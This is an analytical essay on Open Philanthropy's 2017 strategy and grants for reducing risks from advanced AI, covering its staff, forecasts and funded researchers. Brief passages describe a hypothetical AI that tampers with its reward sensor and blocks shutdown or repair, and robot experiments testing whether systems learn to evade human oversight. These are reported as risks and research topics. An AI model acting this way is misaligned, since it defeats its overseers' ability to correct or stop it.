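# Open Philanthropy's 2017 strategy and grants on risks from advanced AI

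## Setting the strategy: the funder, its staff and the case for building a field

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was a grantmaker in San Francisco that worked mainly for two donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. In 2017 it recommended about $40 million in grants to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including $30 million to the research lab OpenAI. Most of the rest went to universities and nonprofits. Two of its staff, Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, publicly explained the strategy behind the grants in 2016 and 2017. The strategy was to fund people first, because nobody could say when powerful AI would arrive or what it would look like. Open Philanthropy called this field building, which meant paying for researchers, positions, training and meetings so that a body of professionals would exist before the world needed its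 advice.

### The funder and how it approved a grant

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In 2011 GiveWell opened an arm to consider giving opportunities of any kind, and ran it with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the two split because most staff already worked on only one of the projects, and because a sister project that made debatable bets could harm GiveWell's reputation for thorough, fairly uncontroversial research.

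The new body was a limited liability company, a form that gave up a tax deduction on running costs but allowed staff to recommend investments and even political contributions. The company employed people but made no grants; Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor directs gifts) paid the grants. It was also small. Good Ventures paid GiveWell $2,453,548 to cover the project's costs for the eight months before the split, or about $3.7 million a year, for an operation that recommended well over $100 million in grants in 2017.

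Each grant had an investigator, a staff member who examined the recipient and made the case for funding. Tuna and Karnofsky then decided whether to approve it. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* calls a grant "recommended" once they had approved it. Staff still had to finalise an agreement and finish due diligence, and the announcement often came months later. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports that the logistics team halved the average time from recommendation to transfer during 2017.

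In a December 2017 talk that GiveWell (2018) published as a transcript, Karnofsky explained how convinced he and Tuna had to be to approve a grant. Half the dollars in a program officer's portfolio should go to grants that he and Tuna could argue for themselves. Another 40% could go to grants they merely found plausible, on the view that the officer knew the area better. The last 10% was discretionary and needed only a check for red flags. Karnofsky wanted few veto points because he practised what he called hits-based giving, in which a funder expects many grants to fail and hopes that a few very large successes make up for the failures.

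OpenAI received three quarters of the year's AI dollars, more than the half that the rule's two looser categories can hold together. If the rule applied to the AI portfolio that year, the approvers must have believed in the OpenAI grant themselves. Readers cannot assume this about the smaller grants. Karnofsky acknowledged in the same talk that Open Philanthropy did not publish research as thorough and legible as GiveWell's, and that it would often discuss failures internally without publishing them. Its published reasoning is incomplete, though unusually full for a foundation.

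### Who worked on AI in 2017

Dewey was the only person assigned to AI full-time. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that ran an AI safety grant program in 2015. Open Philanthropy first contracted with him that year to map the field. As program officer he ran the grants to academic researchers and spent much of his time talking with them about what they might work on.

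The 2017 plan also called for three colleagues, Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Helen Toner, to spend part of their time on this work. Karnofsky had written the strategy and, with Tuna, approved the grants. He left the organisation in April 2024. Beckstead, a philosopher by training, was a program officer who also managed grants to the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, introduced him as involved in major grants on AI and other subjects, and his own page, *About Me*, lists machine learning for AI safety among the areas he managed. He later ran the Future Fund, worked as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety and founded the Secure AI Project.

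Toner, a senior research analyst, worked on AI policy and strategy. She recommended at least two of the year's governance grants, to the UCLA School of Law and to former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, though the only source for this is *Helen Toner*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. After studying Chinese AI in Beijing, she joined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director.

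Luke Muehlhauser leads AI governance grantmaking today, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Luke Muehlhauser*, but in 2017 he was a researcher. His main publication that year was a report on moral patienthood, the question of which beings deserve moral concern for their own sake. Karnofsky's annual review listed it under cause prioritization, not AI. Muehlhauser did contribute to the AI strategy with a history of how young fields grow.

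### Transformative AI and its two kinds of risk

The strategy begins with a concept. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry. This leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a second definition that a person could more easily check. AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

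- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

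The term "transformative AI" is deliberately looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. A system that only sped up science could qualify as transformative even if it failed at many other tasks. This looser definition is useful to a funder who cares about consequences. It also makes any forecast of transformative AI more probable, since there are more ways to meet the definition.

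Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had separated misuse from accidents. Dewey (2017) drew the distinction differently in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to an effective altruism audience. Dewey used "strategic risk" for the risk that comes from how powerful actors respond to the prospect of transformative AI. Governments or companies might race one another, start a preemptive conflict, or use a large lead against most people's interests. Strategic risk is broader than misuse because a race can do damage even if nobody in it means harm.

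Misalignment risk is the risk that influential AI systems do not reliably do what their operators intend. Dewey illustrated it with a picture of a panda, altered so that an image classifier misclassifies it. Karnofsky had a better example for the long-run worry. A reinforcement learning system learns to maximise a reward signal, such as the score in a video game. A much more capable system with access to the real world might find that the surest way to a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it, and then to prevent anyone from switching the system off or repairing it. This would formally solve the problem its designers set. The behaviour might also appear only after deployment, because a weaker system in a test could not have found the strategy. The two kinds of risk are linked when developers race each other, because time and money spent on safety can't be spent on winning.

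Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a globally catastrophic AI accident was not highly likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take, though he noted that informed opinion varied enormously. He gave lower priority to job losses from AI, which he expected to arrive gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. His argument for working on AI risk therefore rested on very large stakes multiplied by a modest probability. He had previously objected to such arguments when the probability was tiny or made up, so he needed a probability he could defend.

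### The estimate: more than 10% by 2036

Karnofsky estimated "at least" a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly, though not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also find at least a 10% chance, and highly confident that it would find at least 1%. Dewey's talk restated the estimate as a greater than 10% chance by 2036, fixing the date so that the 20-year window would not move forward each year.

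Karnofsky looked at expert surveys first. The best available, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, asked leading researchers for the year by which machines would have a 10% chance of doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He gave these estimates little weight because the respondents had probably answered without much thought. He learned even less from extrapolating when computers would match the human brain's computing power.

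Karnofsky's forecast for transformative AI relied mostly on a private exercise. Three technical advisors, Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had been listing the core open problems in AI, meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. Three other early-career researchers joined them. The list did not look especially long, many items might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The participants' pooled estimates put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. By comparison, Karnofsky gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat in the same period, partly because he could name several slow steps it required.

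Karnofsky acknowledged that his three advisors were junior, were friends of his, and were not a representative sample. Outsiders could not check the work, because the advisors' list was unpublished and most of the conversations behind his view were undocumented. He did look for critics. Open Philanthropy requested conversations with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, 25 of which had taken place when he wrote, and he met fewer strong skeptics than he expected. But a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk. He worried openly about an "echo chamber", and the backgrounds of the staff do not remove that concern. Dewey and Beckstead had both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long argued that advanced AI was dangerous. Open Philanthropy funded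 both organisations.

Karnofsky's own history counts on the other side. In 2012 he had published a long critique of MIRI. He then took the lack of support from credentialed experts as a sign that they had strong counterarguments and simply weren't bothering to make them. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described waiting for those counterarguments after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and not finding them. He concluded that no existing academic field was the natural home of expertise on the subject. I find this persuasive as an account of the silence—

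 though it cuts both ways, since a subject without experts also has nobody outside the funder's circle who is well placed to correct its estimate.

### Why a field, and why philanthropists should pay for it

Dewey thought good outcomes from transformative AI were much more likely if professionals had already worked on the problem for years and criticised one another's ideas. He asked his audience to compare this with a world where the technology arrives somewhat by surprise and hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about it. Governments and companies would then have to make up their strategies in a last-minute panic.

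This argument rests more on common sense than on evidence, but some history is relevant. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk. He found that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, professorships, centers and workshops, have mostly been tried before and often work. He studied bioethics most closely. Funders spent an estimated $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and helped create a profession that took authority over medical ethics away from doctors. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984.

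The history supports Dewey's argument that money can help a field grow, and that a field that is ready at the right moment can have great influence. It gives much less support to the other half of his argument, that the influence will be good. Muehlhauser noted that people still dispute whether the influence of bioethics has been good. He also stressed the role of luck, and was unsure how much more slowly the field would have grown without philanthropy.

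Muehlhauser's examples of failure are at least as instructive. Advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, who then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser cautioned that both fields may have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful. Still, Karnofsky feared a similar backlash in AI. He thought alarming media coverage could provoke premature regulation and turn machine learning researchers against the whole subject, and he wanted those researchers involved from the start.

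The next premise was that few others would fund the work. In 2015 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Elon Musk had provided most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's grant program but had since turned to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Dewey reported in 2017 that there had been no large influx of new funders. The premise was less certain for companies. Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that well-funded AI labs might cover every useful angle themselves. When a questioner in December 2017 raised the opposite danger, that Google's spending on capabilities could drown out safety work, he called the worry valid. He answered that even a medium-sized academic field would give a company somewhere to turn for advice,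 though this would help only if the company asked for the advice and listened to it.

Field building also gave Open Philanthropy a way to measure progress. Since nobody can run several trials of the long-term future, Dewey proposed to track how the fields grew and use that growth to judge which grants were making a difference. He admitted that growth might be the wrong goal. A field can add people who work on the wrong problems, or who learn about AI safety and then leave to build more capable systems, and both would look like progress in a headcount. Karnofsky's review of 2017 mentioned an internal review of the AI grants but gave no figures for the growth of the field.

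### Slow work on short timelines

By 2017 Open Philanthropy was testing its AI grants by asking whether they would be useful if AGI arrived within the next 20 years or so. Dewey's reasons were that short timelines still looked plausible and that the staff increasingly thought their money could matter most if AGI came that soon.

The test is in tension with the strategy, because fields usually take decades to mature and Karnofsky described support for them as necessarily slow. If AI might come soon, it could make more sense to pay existing experts to work on the problem now. Dewey replied that for technical research, building a field and funding immediate work were nearly the same thing. He argued that doctoral students in machine learning already had most of the skills, so the fastest way to get more capable people working on alignment was to interest those students in it as early as possible.

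This reply holds up well for a 20-year horizon. Bioethics grew from a handful of conferences into a standard part of medical training in about that time. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2018 would finish in 2023, 13 years before a 2036 deadline but only five before a 2028 one. The reply is much weaker for strategic risk, where Dewey was unsure which people to recruit. The funder later created a separate post for shorter horizons, hiring a program officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects" in April 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ben Goldhaber*.

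An audience member asked Dewey about slowing AI down to give the new fields time to mature. Dewey doubted that this was possible. He thought society was putting so much money and pressure behind AI that a funder had no good way to influence its speed, and that slowing a technology would take a concerted effort by a far larger community. He also questioned whether safety and capabilities were two separate technologies in a race, since in his experience much safety research needed fairly capable systems to work on. In 2016, Karnofsky also objected to regulation because he believed that the AI systems of the time posed few risks and did a lot of good, and that rules might drive research underground or abroad.

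Dewey's point about levers was reasonable for a funder of this size in 2017. His second point is weaker, because safety researchers can need some AI capability without needing it to advance as fast as possible. Neither point addresses whether a funder's own grants might speed AI up. Open Philanthropy had little power over the pace of the whole industry, but it chose which organisations to fund, and its largest grantee in 2017 was a lab trying to build AGI.

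## Choosing technical research grants

Dewey was more confident about how to reduce misalignment risk than strategic risk, because people with the right skills already worked in academic machine learning. He thought a philanthropist could make a direct difference by paying some of them to start working on alignment.

Dewey had two research areas in mind, reward learning and reliability. In reward learning, a system learns what people want by interacting with them, instead of being given a goal that is easy to measure, such as the balance of a bank account. It acts cautiously when it is unsure and a mistake would be serious. The aim of reliability research is to ensure that a system trained in a narrow range of situations doesn't behave very differently in new ones. The researchers Dewey consulted disagreed about how hard these problems would be. Some expected developers to solve alignment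 in the ordinary course of making AI useful, and others saw many problems that nobody knew how to approach. Dewey thought that building a field and then finding the problems easy would be a good outcome.

### The funding puzzle

A research field needs several things at once, which Dewey called a "funding puzzle". Students need professors who can host them, professors need students who want to work on the problems, and both need workshops where they can agree on which questions matter. The workshops depend on professors and students, who organise most of them. In machine learning, workshops usually take place at conferences, which matter more than journals.

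Open Philanthropy started with professors when choosing technical research grants. In 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped the grant would help establish AI safety as an academic field. It also held a workshop where grantees and potential grantees gave talks on alignment.

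Dewey chose grantees through long conversations. In 2015, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had put $1,186,000 into an open call for proposals run by the Future of Life Institute (Open Philanthropy, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, 2017). Dewey thought the funder's interests were unusual and hard to explain, so he wanted to work out projects with professors in person. This method is worse than an open call at reaching strangers, and it takes a great deal of time, which was scarce in a program with one full-time officer.

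### Percy Liang at Stanford

The fullest account of the procedure is Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017). In March 2017 Liang, a computer science professor, received a planning grant of $25,000. It paid for the time he would spend helping the funder decide whether to give him much more. Open Philanthropy then asked him to describe the problems he planned to work on, why they mattered and how he might make progress. He proposed to choose among these topics:

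- protecting machine learning systems from adversarial attacks, such as Dewey's altered panda picture
- verifying that the software implementing a system is correct
- building systems that know what they don't know, so that their stated confidence matches how often they are right
- specifying goals through dialogue in English or an engineered language

Two technical advisors reviewed the proposal. Both were largely positive and told Dewey they recommended the grant, though they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy left the agenda open instead of trying to settle these disagreements first, and planned for Liang to keep talking with its advisors and other grantees. Dewey had some reason to be patient, because he had once doubted a line of research until Liang persuaded him it was likely to be useful.

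In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,337,600 over four years, or about $334,000 a year. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work, and the grant would also support about three graduate students. Open Philanthropy would check in roughly every six months, with shorter conversations about once a month if both sides had time.

Renewal would depend on the advisors' view of Liang's results, his next steps and how well the program had brought students into the field. Open Philanthropy was optimistic, and thought the most likely reason to stop would be Liang deciding that alignment research did not suit him or his students.

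These criteria are sensible, but they don't specify how few papers or students would count as failure. Liang also thought that experiments could verify progress on his topics, but that it would be much harder to evaluate whether the progress helped prevent a catastrophe, which limits what any review could find.

### Berkeley and Montreal

The Berkeley grant was similar in size. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017), two gifts totaling $1,450,016 would support Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan for four years, at about $363,000 a year. Each professor would spend about 20% of their time on the work, with help from four graduate students.

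Levine studied how robots learn, and Dragan studied how they interact with people. Their proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, was the most concrete of the three academic projects. They asked how far current and near-future algorithms could abuse or misread simple instructions when a robot keeps learning in the real world. They also asked what problems would appear that the safety literature had missed, how well existing remedies worked, and whether an observer could detect problems from simple cues.

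In one possible experiment, a robot would have to deliver a container of liquid in a setting where emptying the container first would make the job easier but defeat its purpose. In another, a person would stop the robot or guide it by hand while it pursued a fixed reward. The researchers would watch whether it learned to get around the person, how long that took and whether its strategies worked on other people. In an earlier grasping experiment, Levine had already seen a robot develop an overwhelming preference for rubber erasers because it had found early on a way to grip them.

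Levine and Dragan argued that methods for such experiments would remain useful even if future AI looked nothing like their robots. That seems right, but the findings are less likely to hold for future AI, because a robot that fails to outwit its overseer may just be too weak to do so. In its short public account of the grant, Open Philanthropy gives no reservations and no criteria for renewing it, and notes that the professors could change their focus.

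The Montreal grant was larger but came with less detail about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Open Philanthropy asked the professors how much they could use productively each year. Bengio said $400,000, Pineau and Precup said $200,000, and Open Philanthropy granted both amounts in full.

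Bengio had presented several research directions, which the public account does not list. Open Philanthropy cared more about his position in the field. Its advisors believed that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his lab before moving on, so interest in safety there might spread. Some advisors had reservations about his research plan, but Open Philanthropy was "not especially concerned", since it expected researchers in a new field to disagree.

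Open Philanthropy did, however, give Montreal the clearest renewal criteria of the three. It would probably renew if the advisors and others in the field thought the work was going well, and the two sides understood each other better by 2020. It probably would not renew if Bengio was spending half or more of the money on directions that Open Philanthropy did not find promising.

### Support services and doctoral students

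In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that assisted CHAI. BERI had already helped the center with web development and events. The grant let it hire more contractors and part-time staff, perhaps including research engineers and illustrators, and pay its own core staff. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) justifies the grant on the grounds that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on such services.

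Open Philanthropy had supported students mainly through their professors. Dewey also wanted to fund them directly, because he expected many of the best ideas to come from people who encountered the problem early and had time to explore. He planned a doctoral fellowship for the fall of 2017, which he called experimental. Applications had just closed when Karnofsky described the program in a December talk that GiveWell transcribed.

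The first class followed in May 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists seven fellows, chosen from more than 180 applicants, at an estimated cost of $1,245,000 over five years. The fellows had broad freedom to decide which research would be most valuable. Judging by their biographies, three already worked on something close to safety: Aditi Raghunathan, a student of Liang's, on provable reliability; Felix Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely; and Ruth Fong on the internal workings of neural networks. The other four had strong records in different areas. Noam Brown, for example, had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. Open Philanthropy hoped that such people would turn to the long-term effects of AI if they had time and a community of peers.

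### OpenAI and MIRI

OpenAI had first approached the funder about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing $30 million over three years in general support, which the lab could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Unlike the academic grants, which paid for research on particular problems, this one gave the funder a say in an organisation that might build transformative AI. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or was becoming one with Open Philanthropy's help. The funder also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged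 to Amodei's sister Daniela. The conflict of interest remained after disclosure, because Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisors when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two best candidates for such a partnership.

MIRI's grant was a clear example of hits-based giving, made on the chance that an unusual approach might prove right. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had limited its grant to the institute to $500,000, partly because it doubted the research agenda and could not easily judge the technical quality of the work. A machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding then wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Largely because of that review, Beckstead, the grant investigator, recommended $3.75 million over three years, and the funder now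 aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) adds that the balance of its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical, but that it had become more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

### How such grants can fail

A professor can take safety money and continue the same work under a new name. Dewey noticed a milder version of this at the funder's workshop, where academics explored ideas close to their earlier fields, but from an angle he found more useful. Liang hoped to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning related to advanced AI. That aim is legitimate, but it would make relabeled work hard to recognise.

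Before the grant, Dragan had already co-written papers on how a robot can learn a person's goals and on whether it would let itself be switched off. So she had no need to relabel her work, but it is less clear what the money changed. The best answer is the planned work on human oversight, which would apply her theory to Levine's learning robots.

All three academic grants let the researchers change direction. This freedom suits a young field, but it also makes drift harder to catch. Only the Montreal grant had a stated limit on how much drift the funder would accept.

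The technical advisors were a weak check on research agendas. Their doubts helped keep MIRI's first grant small, but Open Philanthropy went ahead in Montreal despite reservations, and in 2017 one outside review outweighed the advisors' skepticism about MIRI. The advisors seem to have had more influence on the choice of people. They spoke highly of Bengio's abilities, reputation and goals, and that counted for more than their criticism of his plan. Favoring people over plans is defensible when nobody knows which research will pay off, though a reputation in machine learning is poor evidence of judgment about long-term risk. The circle of experts was also small. Steinhardt, a technical advisor in 2016, later became a grantee. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019) lists $1,111,000 over three years for work under his direction.

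A lab may also not need more money. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the Montreal institute seemed "already fairly well-funded" and had limited use for more. Such a lab can spend a new grant on work it would have done anyway and move its older funds elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's best defense is that it was paying for researchers' attention. A $25,000 planning grant is small beside a four-year grant, but it gave Liang a reason to spend time on Open Philanthropy's questions.

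Open Philanthropy applied the same reasoning to its AI fellowship. It offered fellows a $40,000 annual stipend plus tuition and fees, and also invited students who already had funding but liked the program's mission and community (Bergal 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). It chose ten fellows from more than 380 applicants in 2020 and four from 397 in 2021. The program was probably limited more by the number of suitable students, or by the staff time needed to find them, than by money.

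### Renewals, papers and careers

Liang's grant has the clearest record of success by the funder's own test. Open Philanthropy followed it with $1.5 million over three years, about 50% more per year. Longterm Wiki, a site that reposts the funder's grant descriptions, dates this second grant to November 2021. Open Philanthropy later added $250,000 for an engineer on Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), Liang's project to test language models for capabilities, safety and fairness. HELM was not among Liang's 2017 topics, so it is a good argument for letting researchers change direction but only weak evidence that the original agenda succeeded.

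Open Philanthropy's list of grants under the Montreal institute's old name shows no renewal of the 2017 research. The only other entry is a $237,931 project, which Open Philanthropy describes as a study of AI consciousness and moral patienthood. Bengio may have failed the renewal test, or he may not have needed more money; Open Philanthropy has published no explanation. It says it later gave the institute, by then called Mila, $2 million over two years for safety research.

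The later Berkeley awards that Open Philanthropy lists include no second joint grant to Levine and Dragan. Dragan's own lab received more support, including $775,000 in February 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, 2025). MIRI received further general support of $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020.

The funder also used its academic grant model to support new researchers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018) lists $1,145,000 over three years for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, largely to pay students. BERI later served more university groups, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records a later grant of $1,050,000 for interns at CHAI. The fellowship ran for five classes and cost an estimated $8.7 million in total. The last class on the funder's list had eleven fellows, according to Open Philanthropy's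 *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022).

Renewals are useful evidence, because Open Philanthropy had several years to look at the work and could have stopped funding it. But the same organisation made both the original grants and the renewals, with advice from people it selected. It published no count of the papers or careers that came from these grants. When Karnofsky reviewed 2017, most of Open Philanthropy's grants were at most a couple of years old, and the hints of impact he described came from criminal justice and farm animal welfare.

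Individual careers show how hard it is to assign credit. Raghunathan went from Liang's lab to the fellowship, and then Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $87,829 for her research on adversarial robustness. That is the pipeline Dewey wanted, but Raghunathan was already Liang's student and interested in reliable systems when she became a fellow. Dylan Hadfield-Menell now leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group* (2024) lists as a grantee. But Dragan's 2017 proposal already cited the alignment papers he wrote with her, so the 2017 grant cannot have paid for the work that started him in the field.

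Dewey reported that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. This made the strategy look more workable, but it also weakens the case for crediting the grants, since researchers who agreed so readily might have taken up safety work without the money. Open Philanthropy can most plausibly claim that it helped a few labs and their students do so sooner and more easily.

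## Choosing AI governance grants

Open Philanthropy knew where to look for alignment researchers, but it had much less idea where to find people who could advise governments and companies on AI. It was "not really sure how to build this field", Dewey told his 2017 audience. AI governance is the study and practice of the policies, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use advanced AI, and it had no natural academic home. Dewey wanted specialists who combined several kinds of knowledge:

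- geopolitics and global governance
- enough machine learning to understand the forecasts that AI developers were making
- the history of technology policy and of earlier transformative technologies
- existing thought about AI risk, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

These specialists would work out what influential actors should do in different scenarios. Dewey hoped they would plan in detail how rival groups could coordinate instead of racing, and assess which groups or forms of government would use AI more responsibly. He also wanted to know whether driverless trucks might provoke a sudden reaction from the US government. He didn't think people could answer such questions in their spare time.

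People disagree about how open AI labs should be. Those who fear that a small group will take too much power have a reason to want labs to share their work, while those who fear that a single hostile actor could do immense harm have a reason to want secrecy. Dewey called this analysis shallow and thought the answer depended on details that nobody had worked through. He did not see the OpenAI grant as an endorsement of openness, because he understood the lab to be flexible about what it would release.

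Open Philanthropy talked to government groups, think tanks and companies, and made a few experimental grants to see who would do productive work. Between March and July 2017, it funded a researcher at Yale, a new program at UCLA and an established institute at Oxford.

### Allan Dafoe at Yale

The smallest of these bets was on Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science who studied the causes of war and peace. Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts totaling $299,320 for his research on the global politics of advanced AI. Good Ventures' *Yale University* gives the date as July 2017. The money paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. It also covered salary, relocation and health insurance for the part of the work Dafoe would do at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford over the next year.

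Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for the move, but it was reasonable to pay for a political scientist to work beside people with the other skills in Dewey's mix, because no single department had them all. The institute already employed philosophers and computer scientists who thought about advanced AI, and the host of a talk by Dafoe (2017) said he was helping it build a group on AI politics and policy. In the University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Allan Dafoe*, he praised Oxford for bringing together the disciplines his subject needed.

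*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out a research agenda for the young field. Dafoe divided its questions into what AI might be able to do, how governments, firms and publics would pursue their interests, and what institutions they should build if they could cooperate. He asked readers to imagine a leading lab that expects a big push to give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion and cyber operations within six to 24 months. The field's job was to have advice ready for the lab and governments before that happened.

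Dafoe gave a good example of such advice in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world had caught the attention of national security thinkers, but Putin seems to have made it off the cuff while talking to students about their science projects. Dafoe warned that an arms race can start just because each side believes the other is racing, so careless talk about a race can help cause one.

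By the end of 2018 Dafoe's group had five full-time researchers and a new name, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI (2018) counted more than ten research outputs that year, including a report on malicious uses of AI that over 50 news outlets covered and Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy. The count is generous because it includes a manuscript that Bostrom wrote alone and a survey of AI researchers that Dafoe and his co-authors had first released in May 2017, before the Yale award.

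In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended another £323,646 (about $430,000) for Dafoe's work, this time to Oxford. GovAI left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, and had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. It has since become one of the main places where people train for the field. GovAI (2026) reported that its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and that a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships. Alumni of its programs went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute that year. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*.

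Not all of this resulted from Open Philanthropy's $299,320. GovAI traces its history to a research group that started at Yale in 2016, and Dafoe finished the first draft of his agenda in the same month as the award. He had other funders. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) lists a grant of $276,000, nearly as much as the Yale gifts, for work on Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI firms, and ways to verify agreements. Open Philanthropy most likely helped Dafoe hire and move sooner. Its staff also contributed ideas. Dafoe thanked Dewey, Toner, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser in the agenda, and credited Dewey with a clear statement of one of its four catastrophic risks, in which competition gradually forces everyone to give up what they value.

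### A new program at UCLA

The UCLA grant was about five times as large as the Yale gifts. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law* describes a gift of $1,536,222, recommended in May 2017 after Toner investigated it. Professor Edward Parson and assistant professor Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years to do research, publish papers and hold workshops on AI governance.

Parson was a professor of environmental law, and Re helped direct a UCLA program on how science and evidence influence the law. Their backgrounds fit Dewey's hope that the field would learn from the history of technology policy. Open Philanthropy also already knew the school. UCLA Law's *The Science of Solid Policy* notes that it had recently funded a study there of climate engineering and its legal effects. But the funder published no argument for choosing UCLA, no reservations and no test for renewal, and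 its account of the Yale gifts is just as short. It considered the $1.8 million of grants experimental but did not say publicly what result would count as success.

The fellows were meant to be new to the field, which made the grant riskier than funding someone like Dafoe, who had already started working in it. UCLA Law's *UCLA Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence, Law, and Policy* advertised a two-year faculty post, starting in the fall of 2017, that combined research with teaching and help with conferences. That gives a newcomer little time to learn the subject and then influence the field, and Dafoe thought that just getting up to speed could take several months.

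The program did produce work. UCLA Law (2019) announced a website, AIPULSE, with eight opening pieces from a 2018 workshop. Their subjects included safety regulation, national security and economic equality. A summer institute in 2019 produced more pieces. eScholarship's *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)* (2025) lists 18 pieces, which drew 1,378 requests between January and April 2025. One paper, on governing AI through "soft law", accounted for 557 of those requests. The titles range from autonomous weapons to an app that changes how drivers navigate, so some of the work seems only distantly related to transformative AI.

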